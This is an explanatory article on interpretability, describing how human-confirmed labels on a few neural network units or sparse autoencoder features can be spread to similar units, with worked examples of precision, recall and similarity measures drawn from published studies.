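# Spreading human-confirmed labels from a few neural network units to many others

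## What a label on a unit is, and why one would spread it

Label spreading lets people describe the inside of a neural network without inspecting every part by hand. A person studies a few parts of the network and labels each one with what it responds to. Software then looks for other parts that behave the same way and gives them the same label, and people check a sample of the result. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

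### Units and activations

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer is a list of numbers that the network computes from earlier layers. Each position in the list is a neuron, and its number for a given input is its activation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The neuron's activation is high when the picture contains a dog's head, whichever way it faces. Its activation might be 9 for a terrier, 8 for a beagle and near 0 for a bus.

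A unit is anything that has one numerical value for each input and could be given a label. It can be a single neuron or a direction in a layer's activation space. A direction is a weighted sum of the activations of neurons in that layer, such as half of one neuron's activation plus half of another's.

### Units with several meanings

Many neurons do not fit a single label. Neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues generated images to activate it as strongly as possible, and these showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a quality common to all three. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require that changing the neuron's activation changes the network's behaviour with respect to each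 of the concepts.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. InceptionV1 has a neuron for cars in one layer, and in the next layer it spreads the car information over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. This saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reproduced the effect in very small networks, where five features can share two dimensions if each occurs rarely enough. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point to work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

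A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling such mixtures apart. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of one layer of the first. From the layer's activations *h* it computes a much longer list *z*, in which nearly all entries are zero, and from *z* it rebuilds *h*. Each entry of *z* is the activation of one SAE feature, and each feature has its own fixed direction in the layer. In the standard version, training minimises

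‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the columns of *D* are the features' directions, each of length 1. The first term is the error in rebuilding *h*. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries of *z*, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses, and it makes it costly to use many features at once.

Example:

In an invented example, a layer has two neurons and its SAE has three features: "dog" with direction (1, 0), "cat" with direction (0, 1) and "car" with direction (0.6, 0.8). A photograph of a car produces the activations (3, 4). The first neuron alone is ambiguous, because a dog could also bring it to 3. The SAE can rebuild (3, 4) exactly as 3 of "dog" plus 4 of "cat", or as 5 of "car". The entries add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower for "car". A photograph with a dog and a cat at these strengths would give the same activations, and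 the SAE would wrongly represent it as "car".

SAE features count as units too, and most current labelling work deals with them.

### A label as a claim that can be false

A label is a short description of what a unit responds to, what it does to the network's output, or both. A label such as "dog heads" is therefore a claim about the unit, and a test can refute it.

A claim about a unit's responses can fail in two ways. The unit may be active on inputs that do not fit the label, or inactive on inputs that do. Label precision is the share of activating inputs that fit the label, and label recall is the share of fitting inputs that activate the unit. If the dog unit is active on 100 photographs and 90 of them show dog heads, label precision is 0.9. If the whole collection holds 200 photographs of dog heads, label recall is only 0.45, and "dog heads" is too broad a description of what the unit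 responds to.

An accurate label can fit more than one unit. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) deals with cases where many features fit the same description. For example, the label "dog" may be accurate both for a unit that responds to muzzles and for one that responds to the word "dog" in a caption.

### More units than people can inspect

GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model that is small by present standards, has 307,200 neurons. One person spending five minutes on each would need more than 25,000 hours to inspect them all.

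In May 2023 OpenAI published machine-written explanations for all of them in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023). For each neuron, GPT-4, a much larger model, received passages of text with the neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. It then predicted the activations on further passages using only the explanation. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI also found that GPT-4's explanations were worse than human-written ones.

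A high score was also weak evidence. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited 300 neurons drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 with scores of 0.8 or more, using generated sentences that fitted each label and other sentences that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the inputs that fitted its label (label recall), and only 50% of the inputs that activated it fitted the label (label precision). The paper swaps these two terms because it treats the label as a prediction of when the neuron will be active. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

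The scoring method explains part of this. It used ten passages per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label also covers "2001". The label scores perfectly unless one of the ten passages contains "2001", which is unlikely when they are drawn from a large collection of text.

The same researchers tested whether the neurons affected the output as their labels suggested. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activation of a supposed "years" neuron with the value it takes when the year is 2000. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to 2001. They found no evidence that the neurons affected the output in this way. A label that describes what a neuron responds to therefore needs a separate test before anyone uses it to describe how the neuron affects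 the output.

The number of units has grown since then. SAEs now routinely yield between 100,000 and 10 million features per model, according to *Descriptive Collision*. Machine-written labels have also become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods but only $1,300 to $8,500 with its own, depending on the model that wrote the labels.

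Labels have become cheaper to produce, but their accuracy has not improved as much. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which presents a method for generating labels, examined 200 random features of an SAE for Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, and their existing labels on Neuronpedia, a public site for such data. For 155 features, the most strongly activating texts showed no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate label, which is 11.5% of the sample. These figures come from one layer of one model, and other SAEs may do better, but they show that a database can contain labels for features that no short description fits. Labels that a person has confirmed are more trustworthy but scarce, so it would be useful for each one to cover more than one unit.

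### The work starts again with every network

A second reason concerns new networks. In *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?*, a post online by July 2022, John Wentworth complained that researchers must redo much of their interpretability work whenever a new network appears, and even more when the architecture or type of data changes. Physicists' work on the laws of mechanics was worth the investment because they could keep reusing the results. Most of what researchers learn about the inside of one network stops being useful when the next one replaces it, so there is little commercial incentive to pay for the research.

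Wentworth's own remedy was to develop "selection theorems", mathematical results about which internal structures training produces in a broad class of environments. A researcher who found an interesting structure in one network would use the theorems to identify the feature of the environment that led to it, and then to predict where to find the corresponding structure in another network. He acknowledged that the theorems he needed did not yet exist.

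Wentworth also considered searching two networks directly for matching structure, but dismissed this as computationally hopeless. He offered little more than a joke about a neon sign flashing "NP COMPLETE", but the reasoning behind it is standard. If each network is a graph of connected units, the task is to find a copy of part of one graph inside the other. Nobody knows a method that solves this quickly in every case, and the number of candidates grows exponentially. There are close to 10⁶⁰ ways to match 20 units in one network to 20 different units among 1,000 in another. Wentworth added that with a direct search, there would be no way to tell in advance which change in architecture would make it stop working.

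A commenter on the post thought the difficulty was overstated. Earlier work on image networks had produced families of synthetic pictures to which particular nodes responded in a regular way, such as pictures of boundaries between fine and coarse patterns at different angles. The commenter suggested showing the same pictures to a second network, recording how strongly every node responded, and finding the node whose responses were most similar to those of the original node. The proposed measure was cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are at right angles. One could then repeat the process for the nodes that feed into the matching node.

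Such a search is feasible. Two networks the size of GPT-2 XL have about 94 billion pairs of neurons between them, but each pair needs only simple arithmetic. The commenter conceded that choosing the best combination of matches could bring the exponential problem back, but expected little trouble in practice if each well-understood node had only one plausible counterpart. The commenter also doubted that the idea would work for text, because it is hard to vary a sentence as smoothly as one can rotate a picture.

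Wentworth replied that the commenter had already identified most of the problems, and added that single nodes may be the wrong things to compare. Networks also hold interpretable information in directions across many neurons, and in rank-one updates to matrices, which change a table of connection weights in one simple pattern.

The commenter's proposal avoids the graph search because it compares units' responses and ignores their wiring, so a match does not show that two units compute their activations in the same way or have the same effect. Wentworth's reply is harder to answer, though SAEs partly address it. They turn directions into a list of features that software can compare one at a time, as it would compare neurons. The comparison is then only as good as the SAE, and it still leaves out whatever the network stores in its weights alone. Wentworth also had a stricter standard, since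 he thought most of the value of interpretability lay in a guarantee that nothing was missed.

### The assumption behind all spreading

Every form of label spreading assumes that units that behave alike mean alike.

Olah and colleagues give a simple case in which this fails. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies can have highly correlated activations, because most photographs of dogs contain fur. Only unusual pictures, such as a fur rug or a hairless dog, activate one detector but not the other. Two units can therefore be called alike only on the inputs that somebody chose to test, and ordinary dog photographs would be a poor choice here.

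Spreading labels between networks also assumes that the second network contains a counterpart to the labeled unit. Olah and colleagues observed curve detectors in several image networks, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and VGG19, but called their evidence anecdotal. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where networks arrive at similar algorithms but encode them differently, from strong universality, where the internal representations themselves converge. They consider the strong form less well supported. Copying labels from a unit in one network to a unit in another, unlike spreading them inside one network, depends on something close to the strong form, at least for the units in question.

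### The procedure in five steps

Most published studies test a single step of the procedure, and few carry out all of it. The full procedure is described below, using an invented dog unit as an example.

1. Confirm. A person looks at the photographs that activate the unit most strongly, then tries wolves, cats and fur rugs. The unit is active only on dogs, so the person confirms the label "dog heads". This is a seed label, from which spreading starts.

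2. Compare. Software runs the same 10,000 photographs through the network and through a second one, and records the activation of every unit on each photograph. Two units have activations very similar to those of the dog unit: unit B in the same network and unit C in the other. Unit D resembles the dog unit and a confirmed "wolf" unit about equally.

3. Spread. B and C receive the label "dog heads". These are spread labels, because no person has examined either unit. D stays without a label, since the evidence does not favour one label over the other. Leaving a unit unlabelled for this reason is abstention.

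4. Check. People examine a random sample of the spread labels, which is a spot-check. B and C are both in the sample. C passes, but B turns out to be active on bears and fur rugs as well.

5. Correct. The person replaces B's label with "fur", which becomes a new seed label. Software withdraws "dog heads" from any unit that received it only through B, adds fur rugs and hairless dogs to the test photographs, and repeats the comparison.

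## Confirming the first labels

A mistake in a seed label does more damage than one in an ordinary label, because software copies it to every unit that resembles the seed. If a person confirms "dog heads" for a unit that actually responds to fur, and 40 other units resemble it, 41 units end up with the wrong label.

Before a label may spread, a person should therefore examine:

- inputs that fit the label;
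- ordinary inputs that do not fit it;
- near misses, which closely resemble fitting inputs but lack what the label describes;
- the network's output when someone changes the unit's activation, if the label claims an effect on the output.

### Inputs that fit and inputs that do not

Inputs that fit a label are enough to measure its recall but not its precision, because they leave out everything else that activates the unit. For example, a unit that is active on every input has perfect recall for any label, even if most of those inputs don't fit it.

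In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) trained a network to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, highways and streets. They examined the 64 neurons of a layer near the output. For each neuron, they collected the photographs that brought it to at least 80% of its maximum activation and those that left it at 20% or less. They then used concept induction, a form of automated logical reasoning, to search about two million Wikipedia categories for one that covered the objects in the first group but not those in the second. For neuron 1, the best match was "cross_walk".

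The researchers tested each label on new photographs, which they found by searching for the label in Google Images. They accepted a label if at least 80% of these photographs activated the neuron, regardless of how often other photographs activated it. Labels for twenty neurons passed. A program wrote the labels, and the researchers confirmed them with this fixed rule alone, so no person judged them.

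In the final test, 43 of 47 crosswalk photographs (91.49%) activated neuron 1, and so did 28.94% of the other photographs. These percentages make sense if "activated" means any activation above zero. The paper defines "activate" as reaching 80% of the neuron's maximum, but the maximum was 10.90 and the average activation on the crosswalk photographs was only 4.17, so 91.49% of them cannot have reached that threshold.

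To get from these figures to label precision, one also needs the base rate *b*, the share of all inputs that fit the label. If *r* is label recall and *f* is the share of non-fitting inputs that activate the unit, then

label precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Example:

Suppose 1% of 10,000 photographs show a crosswalk. The neuron is active on about 91 of the 100 crosswalk photographs and about 2,865 of the other 9,900. Only 91 of its 2,956 activations are on crosswalks, which is a label precision of about 3%. If half of the photographs showed crosswalks, label precision would be 76%.

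Label precision therefore depends on the collection of inputs, and it means little without a base rate. The ratio *r*/*f* is more stable because it does not depend on how common crosswalks are. For the crosswalk neuron it is about 3.2, so an activation roughly triples the odds that the photograph shows a crosswalk.

Other neurons did much worse. A follow-up paper, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), reports that neuron 0 activated for 90.4% of the photographs for "building and dome" and 78.2% of other photographs, a ratio below 1.2. If 1% of photographs showed a domed building, an activation would raise the probability of one to 1.15%. The same neuron had met the 2023 rule for the simpler label "building", but in the final test it activated for 81.0% of buildings and 73.4% of everything else, a gap small enough to be chance.

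A later version of the study, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024), compared three ways of producing labels under the same kind of rule. It counted 19 distinct confirmed labels from concept induction, 14 from GPT-4 and 5 from CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text to pick a label from a list of common words. Since the rule ignores photographs that don't fit the label, these counts mostly compare recall.

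A person confirming a seed can measure label precision by running the network on a large random collection of photographs, drawing 100 of those that activate the unit, and counting how many fit the label. The sample must include weak activations as well as strong ones, because the label came from the photographs with the highest activations, and those will nearly always fit it.

### Error margins

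The follow-up paper attempts to attach a warning to each label, an "error margin". This is the share of non-fitting photographs that activate the neuron beyond a chosen cut-off, which is zero, 20%, 40% or 60% of the neuron's maximum. Stricter cut-offs give much smaller margins. For "building and dome", the margin falls from 78.2% at zero to 45.1% at 20%, 14.6% at 40% and 2.6% at 60%.

A stricter cut-off also excludes photographs that fit the label, and the paper gives label recall only for the cut-off at zero. In the 2023 test, half of the crosswalk photographs activated neuron 1 at 4.13 or less, which is 38% of its maximum, so a cut-off at 40% would miss more than half of them.

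Dalal and colleagues also misinterpret the margin. The neuron labelled "buffet" has a margin of 12.4% at the 20% cut-off, which means that 12.4% of non-buffet photographs activate it above that cut-off. They conclude that at most about 12.4% of detections above the cut-off are wrong, but that share also depends on how common buffets are in the photographs. If 1% of photographs show a buffet, at least 92% of the detections would be wrong.

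The researchers then checked whether margins from Google Images held for photographs from ADE20K, the collection they had used to train the network. They paid crowd workers to mark which of the labels applied to each of 1,050 ADE20K photographs. In 72 of 132 combinations of label and cut-off, significantly fewer photographs that didn't fit the label activated the neuron in ADE20K than in Google Images, as the researchers had hoped. A second test also supported them, but it adds little because it used only combinations that had passed the first.

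Some margins were clearly too low. At the 20% cut-off, 6.8% of non-fitting photographs from Google Images activated the crosswalk neuron, but 16.4% of those from ADE20K did. The "buffet" margins were too low at all four cut-offs. This may be because the two collections contain different kinds of non-fitting scenes. Anyone confirming a seed should therefore use the kind of input for which people will later rely on the label.

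The paper's most useful result may concern groups of neurons. Neuron 22 was active on 99.4% of skyscraper photographs and on 54.9% of others. When the researchers required neurons 22, 26, 54 and 63 to be active together, the figures were 80.6% and 13.1%. The ratio of the first figure to the second, *r*/*f*, rose from 1.8 to 6.2. "Skyscraper" therefore describes the group better than any of its members, and a person who confirmed the label for neuron 22 alone would start from a weak seed.

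### Near misses

Random photographs rarely show what a unit responds to, because most differ in many ways at once from the photographs that fit the label. The photographs that activated the crosswalk neuron without fitting its label came from searches such as "central reservation", "road and car" and "fire hydrant". Other parts of a road may have activated the neuron, as the researchers suspected. Comparing photographs of the same kind of street with and without a crosswalk would test this. If both activate the neuron equally, the label should be about streets.

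Software can look for such pairs. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) starts with the images that activate a unit most. For each one, the method searches the collection for the most similar image on which the unit's activation is below its average. To measure similarity, it uses a second model that converts similar images into similar lists of numbers. This produces two sets of images, and the label should describe what the first set has and the second lacks.

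One unit in the experiments shows the benefit of also using similar images with low activation. Nearly all of the unit's top images contained spiders, and methods that used only those images labelled it "spider" or "garden_spider". The low-activation images also showed spiders and insects, but no webs. The method that used both sets chose "spider_web". The fifth-highest image, a web without a spider, supports this label.

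The gain also appeared on average. When a model that describes images saw both sets, it produced 529 different labels among 600 suggestions, compared with 390 when it saw only the top images. To test the selected labels, the team generated images from each one and measured how strongly they activated the unit. Images generated from the contrastive method's labels activated the units more strongly than those generated from the comparison methods' labels.

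The method can also remove too much. It represents each top image as a list of numbers *p*, and its similar counterpart as *q*, both scaled to length 1. It then computes

*p* − γ(*p*·*q*)*q*

which subtracts what the two images share, with γ between 0 and 1 setting how much. For a unit that responded to elephants, the counterparts were other animals from the same habitat. Full subtraction removed most of what makes an elephant an animal, and the method chose "elephant_tree", a plant. With γ at 0.5 it returned to "african_elephant". A person looking at the same pictures would hardly make this mistake. Models selected and scored the labels in these experiments, so the two sets of images are best used as material for a person to examine.

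Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, test labels on images made for the purpose:

1. Select. They keep only units with a clear preference, where the 99th percentile of activations is much higher than the median.
2. Hypothesise. They sort the parts of the images that activate a unit most into groups, and a model suggests labels for each group. A polysemantic unit can thus receive several labels.
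3. Verify. An image generator draws pictures from each label, and the software counts how many bring the unit above the level that only 1% of ordinary images reach.

In the paper, one unit had two suggested labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26% of the pictures for "small round beards" passed, compared with 98% for "curly dense coat". Both labels came from images that strongly activated the unit, so a person who looked only at those images could have confirmed either.

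The paper reports that, on average, 86.3% of generated pictures passed for its own labels and 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect's. The 86.3% covers only the labels left after the method discards those that score below average. Without this verification step, the figure is 72.9%.

The score also measures only a form of recall, so a label that is too narrow can still score high. A unit that responds to all dogs would pass with the label "curly dense coat", because most pictures for that label would probably show dogs. Testing the unit on pictures of smooth-haired dogs would show that the label is too narrow. Generated pictures are a poor test when they look different from the network's normal inputs. For a network trained on satellite images, the average score fell to 75.5%.

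### What people see in the examples

None of these tests shows whether people can find a common theme in what activates a unit, or whether two people would find the same one. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2019) studied both questions with five people and a network that recognises bird species. For each of 12 species, they trained a small additional network that reproduced the original network's score from 5 features instead of 4,096. They made activation maps, which highlight the part of a photograph responsible for a feature's activation. The participants sorted the maps for each species into groups and named the groups, for example "eye" or "wing", but could leave maps unnamed.

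For most species, participants left roughly 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed. Some of these maps highlighted the edge of the photograph or a patch of background, and others made sense but had too few similar maps to form a group. Participants largely agreed on which maps to name. On average, when two people's choices were compared, both had named 79% of the maps that at least one of them had named.

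People also tended to group the maps similarly. When the researchers matched each of one person's groups with at most one of another's, 78% of the maps that both people had named fell into matching groups. When one person's group could match several of the other's, the figure was 91%. The difference suggests that people often disagreed about how finely to divide the maps. In one case, a person's "wing" group largely overlapped with another's "open wing" group.

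These results are encouraging, but they do not confirm labels for single units. The researchers mixed the maps from all five features of a species, so a group could contain maps from several features, and one feature could appear in several groups. They also did not test the names on new photographs, so even if five people all see a beak in the same maps, they may be wrong about what activates the feature.

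Another reason for caution is that people can score above chance on a common test of whether they understand a unit without knowing what it responds to. In this test, people see images that activate a unit strongly and weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have been right half of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, presumably because they could still use the weakly activating images to rule out one answer.

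In the main study, 377 people either clicked where they expected an SAE feature to be active in a new image or described the feature in their own words. They felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, one of six image networks in the study. But for this network, their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least with each other.

It is sensible to have two people separately write a seed label for each unit, then predict the unit's activation on images neither has seen. Their confidence in a label should not count as evidence that it is correct.

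### The effect on the output

A unit can pass every test on inputs and still have no effect that matches its label, as the supposed "years" neurons of GPT-2 XL did. In a small test on the output, Ji and colleagues removed an image-network neuron that was most active on cats' eyes, and the network became less accurate mainly on cat species. This supports a label that links the neuron to recognising cats, but it does not show that eyes specifically matter, since a neuron for whole cat faces could have the same effect.

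In a language model, a person can raise a unit's activation and list the words that become more likely. Suppose a unit is active on text about Paris, and raising its activation makes "France" more likely. "Paris" then describes the unit's inputs, and "makes 'France' more likely" describes its effect. The person should also change an unrelated unit by a similar amount for comparison, because any large change may disturb the output.

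A negative result is harder to interpret, because removing one unit may change nothing if several units carry the same information. In that case, the label can still be valid, but only as a description of the unit's inputs.

### Choosing the seeds

Confirmation takes time, so the choice of units matters. Three kinds deserve priority.

Reviewers should start with large groups, where each confirmed label can spread to many other units. Within a group, they should choose a unit near the middle, because a unit at the edge may have a peculiarity that the others lack, and spreading its label would wrongly attribute that peculiarity to all of them.

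Doubtful units are also worth checking by hand. If a unit resembles both "dog heads" and "wolves", a person's decision about it helps to label similar units that fall between the two. Sometimes no label will fit. That is a useful result, and the experience with bird photographs suggests that it will be common.

Finally, people should check units where a false label would do the most harm, even if few other units resemble them. In a network that examines skin lesions, a false label on a unit connected with melanoma could mislead a doctor, while one on a unit for image borders probably would not.

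Example:

Suppose one seed has 400 similar units and a 2% chance of being wrong, which gives an average of 8 wrong spread labels. Another has 5 similar units and a 20% chance of being wrong, which gives an average of 1. The first deserves more testing, unless each wrong label in the second group would do more than eight times as much harm.

### Wording the label

A label that is too broad has high precision and low recall. "Animals" fits everything that activates a dog unit, but most animals do not activate it. A label that is too narrow has low precision and high recall. Using both measures therefore helps to find the right wording.

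Example:

In a collection of photographs, 300 show a spider, 100 show a web, and 60 show both. A unit is active on exactly the 100 photographs with a web.

| Label | Label precision | Label recall | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| "spider or web" | 1.00 | 0.29 | too broad |
| "spider on a web" | 0.60 | 1.00 | too narrow |
| "spider" | 0.60 | 0.20 | wrong object |
| "web" | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |

Real units rarely match a label this closely, so a person may have to choose between a short label with known exceptions and a longer one that fits better. A seed's record should include the exceptions, because they indicate which inputs to try on the units that receive the label.

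The record should also state the cut-off for counting the unit as active and the kind of input the person tested it on. Many of the crosswalk pictures that failed to activate neuron 1 were computer-generated, so its label holds for photographs at most. Similarly, tests on English text support a label only for English, since the unit may respond differently in other languages.

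## Deciding whether two units are alike

Two units can be alike in what activates them, in how they affect the output, or in their weights. The measure used determines whether the part of a seed label about inputs or the part about effects may spread from one unit to the other.

### Correlation of activations

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation between the two units' activations on the same inputs:

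*r*(*u*, *v*) = (1/*N*) Σ [(*u*ᵢ − μᵤ)/σᵤ] · [(*v*ᵢ − μᵥ)/σᵥ]

Here *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the activations on input *i*, μ is a unit's mean activation, σ is its standard deviation, and *N* is the number of inputs. The result is 1 if the activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Scale does not affect it, so a unit whose activations are always twice as large as another's has a correlation of 1 with it.

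The activations being compared must come from the same piece of input. This takes some work with text, because language models differ in how they divide it into tokens (words or parts of words). *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) cuts the text only where both models have a boundary, and averages each neuron's activations within each piece. For image networks, it stretches one network's grid of image patches to fit the other's.

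Correlation reflects weak activations as well as strong ones, but it can be fairly high even when one of the units also responds to something else. Suppose one unit is active on pictures of dogs, and another on the same pictures and an equal number of pictures of cars. If each kind of picture makes up 1% of the collection and units are either fully active or inactive, the correlation is 0.70. The label "dogs" would be wrong for half of the second unit's activations.

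### The choice of inputs

Like the detectors of fur and dog bodies, two units can look alike on one set of inputs and differ on another.

Example:

In an invented example, unit P is active on any passage that contains the word "import", and unit Q only on passages about trade. In English prose, both are active on the same 1% of passages. In program code, where "import" loads a library, P is active on 3% of passages and Q on 0.03%, all of which also activate P. If an active unit always has the value 1 and an inactive one 0, the correlation depends on the mixture:

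| Inputs | Correlation of P and Q |
|---|---|
| English prose only | 1.00 |
| 88% prose, 12% code | 0.84 |
| half prose, half code | 0.50 |
| code only | 0.10 |

Code makes up about 12% of the Pile, the text collection that Dravid and colleagues used. With that much code, P and Q look like a good match, even though 29% of P's activations have nothing to do with trade. It is safer to calculate the correlation separately for each kind of input and apply the spread label only to the kinds with a high correlation.

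The matches also depend on the images used to find them. Dravid and colleagues matched neurons between two image networks, first using real photographs and then using generated images. The generated images produced about 93% as many matches, and roughly 80% of the matches found with either set were found with both, so about one in seven of the matches from real photographs were not found with the generated images.

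Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, which compares whole networks. They trained a network to recognise digits in photographs, then taught it to answer "9" whenever a picture contained a small black diamond. They measured how much more alike the outputs of two versions were when both were saved before this change, or both after it, than when one was saved before and one after. The gap was 0.09 on ordinary pictures and 0.62 on pictures with the diamond. Anyone who did not know about the diamond would probably have missed the change.

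### The strongest examples

A simpler comparison uses only the inputs that activate each unit most strongly. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of inputs, their overlap is

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

which is the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in at least one. This is the Jaccard index. It ignores how strong the activations are, and with short lists it can miss units that are very similar. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 photographs show dogs, and that two dog units rank them in unrelated orders. Their lists of 20 strongest examples will share 0.4 photographs on average, so most pairs of lists will have nothing in common.

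Longer lists reduce this problem. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) uses the Jaccard distance, 1 − *J*, to compare neurons' activation regions, which are the sets of inputs on which the neurons are active.

Another solution is to compare what the examples show. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, do this in four steps:

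1. They collect the images that activate a unit most, and crop each one to the part that matters for the unit.
2. An outside model such as CLIP converts each crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content.
3. They average the embeddings. In their main experiments, 30 images per unit were enough for the average to settle.
4. They compare two units by the cosine between their averages *a* and *b*, which is *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖).

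The two dog units would now count as similar, even with no photographs in common. The units can also belong to different layers or networks. Because CLIP embeds text too, software can choose a unit's label from a list that people have written, without anyone confirming each choice. It leaves the unit unlabelled if no label fits better than an empty text.

Two units can have similar embeddings in the outside model but play different roles in the network. For example, Dreyer and colleagues note that zebra stripes and boarfish stripes are similar in meaning but may play different roles in a network that tells the two animals apart. Averaging the embeddings can also hide that a unit is polysemantic, since the average for images of cats and cars represents neither well. To find such units, the researchers divide the images into two groups and check how far apart the group averages are.

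### Directions in a shared space

Software can also compare units without running the network on any inputs, by computing the cosine between their weight vectors. This works for two SAE features from the same layer of the same network, because their directions are defined over the same neurons.

Each feature has two such directions, an encoder vector that determines when the feature is active and a decoder vector that the feature adds to the layer. Similar encoder vectors are therefore evidence that two features share a label about their inputs, and similar decoder vectors are evidence that they share a label about their effects. A feature's two vectors are closely aligned in the SAEs for Gemma 2, but they may not be elsewhere.

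Between networks, the cosine can be completely misleading.

Example:

One network stores "dog" in its first neuron and "car" in its second. Another network does the same job with the neurons in the opposite order. The direction for "dog" is (1, 0) in the first network and (0, 1) in the second, so the cosine between the two directions is 0. The cosine between "dog" in the first network and "car" in the second is 1.

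Reordered units are the simplest difference between separately trained networks. According to the forum post *Features of SAEs are universal*, the networks' SAE features agree only up to an unknown rotation, so one has to estimate that rotation before comparing directions.

### The weight-based account of SAE features

In language models, weights can also link a feature to particular tokens. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate two lists of scores, each with one entry per token:

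input scores = *W*_E *e*

output scores = *W*_U norm(*d*)

Here *e* is the feature's encoder vector and *d* is its decoder vector. The table *W*_E holds the direction that represents each token at the network's input, and *W*_U holds the direction that raises each token's score in the output. "Norm" is the rescaling the network applies just before the output. A token with a high input score tends to activate the feature, and the feature makes tokens with high output scores more likely. For example, one feature of Gemma 2 9B has high output scores for "freezer", "ice" and "frozen".

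Liu and Deng's lists can be used to compare features, although they did not do this themselves. If two features have similar output scores, they directly promote the same tokens. The comparison also works between networks with the same vocabulary, because each entry then stands for the same token in both.

But many features have no clear token list. The researchers tested whether a feature's top tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and whether its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. On average, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed all three tests for output scores. This share depends on cut-offs the researchers chose after inspecting examples. A language model's judgments closely matched the resulting classification, but people did not confirm labels for the features.

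How useful each list is also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, input scores were informative mainly in early layers and output scores in late ones. In the Gemma models, which use the same table for reading and writing tokens, both lists were clearest in early and late layers.

To test the predictions, Liu and Deng set one feature's activation to zero and measured the change in the score of its top token. They compared this with the effect of zeroing another feature of similar size, active at the same position, that had failed the tests. Zeroing the first feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model.

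Some features mainly influence attention, the mechanism that carries information from one position in a text to another. Removing such a feature changed attention in the next layer far more than removing a comparison feature did. Token lists don't show this role, so two features with equally unclear lists may have very different functions.

### Effects on the output

A more direct way to compare effects is to raise each unit's activation on the same prompts and record how much every token's score changes. The correlation between the two lists of changes measures how similar the effects are. This method includes effects that pass through later layers, which the output scores above leave out, but the result holds only for the prompts and size of change tested.

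Measuring a unit's activations is a poor substitute for measuring its effect on the model's output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave sparse autoencoder (SAE) features of two Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, they greatly increased the feature's activation after the words "In my experience," and measured whether one of the 20 became much more likely. Few features scored high on both.

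A feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. When the researchers raised its activation far enough, the model began to repeat "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". A feature in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 and led the model to write about hair, but its input score was 0.

An input score of 0 means only that the tokens that activate the hair feature are not the ones it promotes. Something recognisable may still activate it.

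### Tensor similarity

The measures so far depend on chosen inputs or on a particular arrangement of weights. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid both problems for multilinear networks, in which every output is a polynomial of the inputs. They collect the polynomial's coefficients in a table, or tensor, and calculate

similarity = ⟨*A*|*M*|*B*⟩ / (‖*A*‖ ‖*B*‖)

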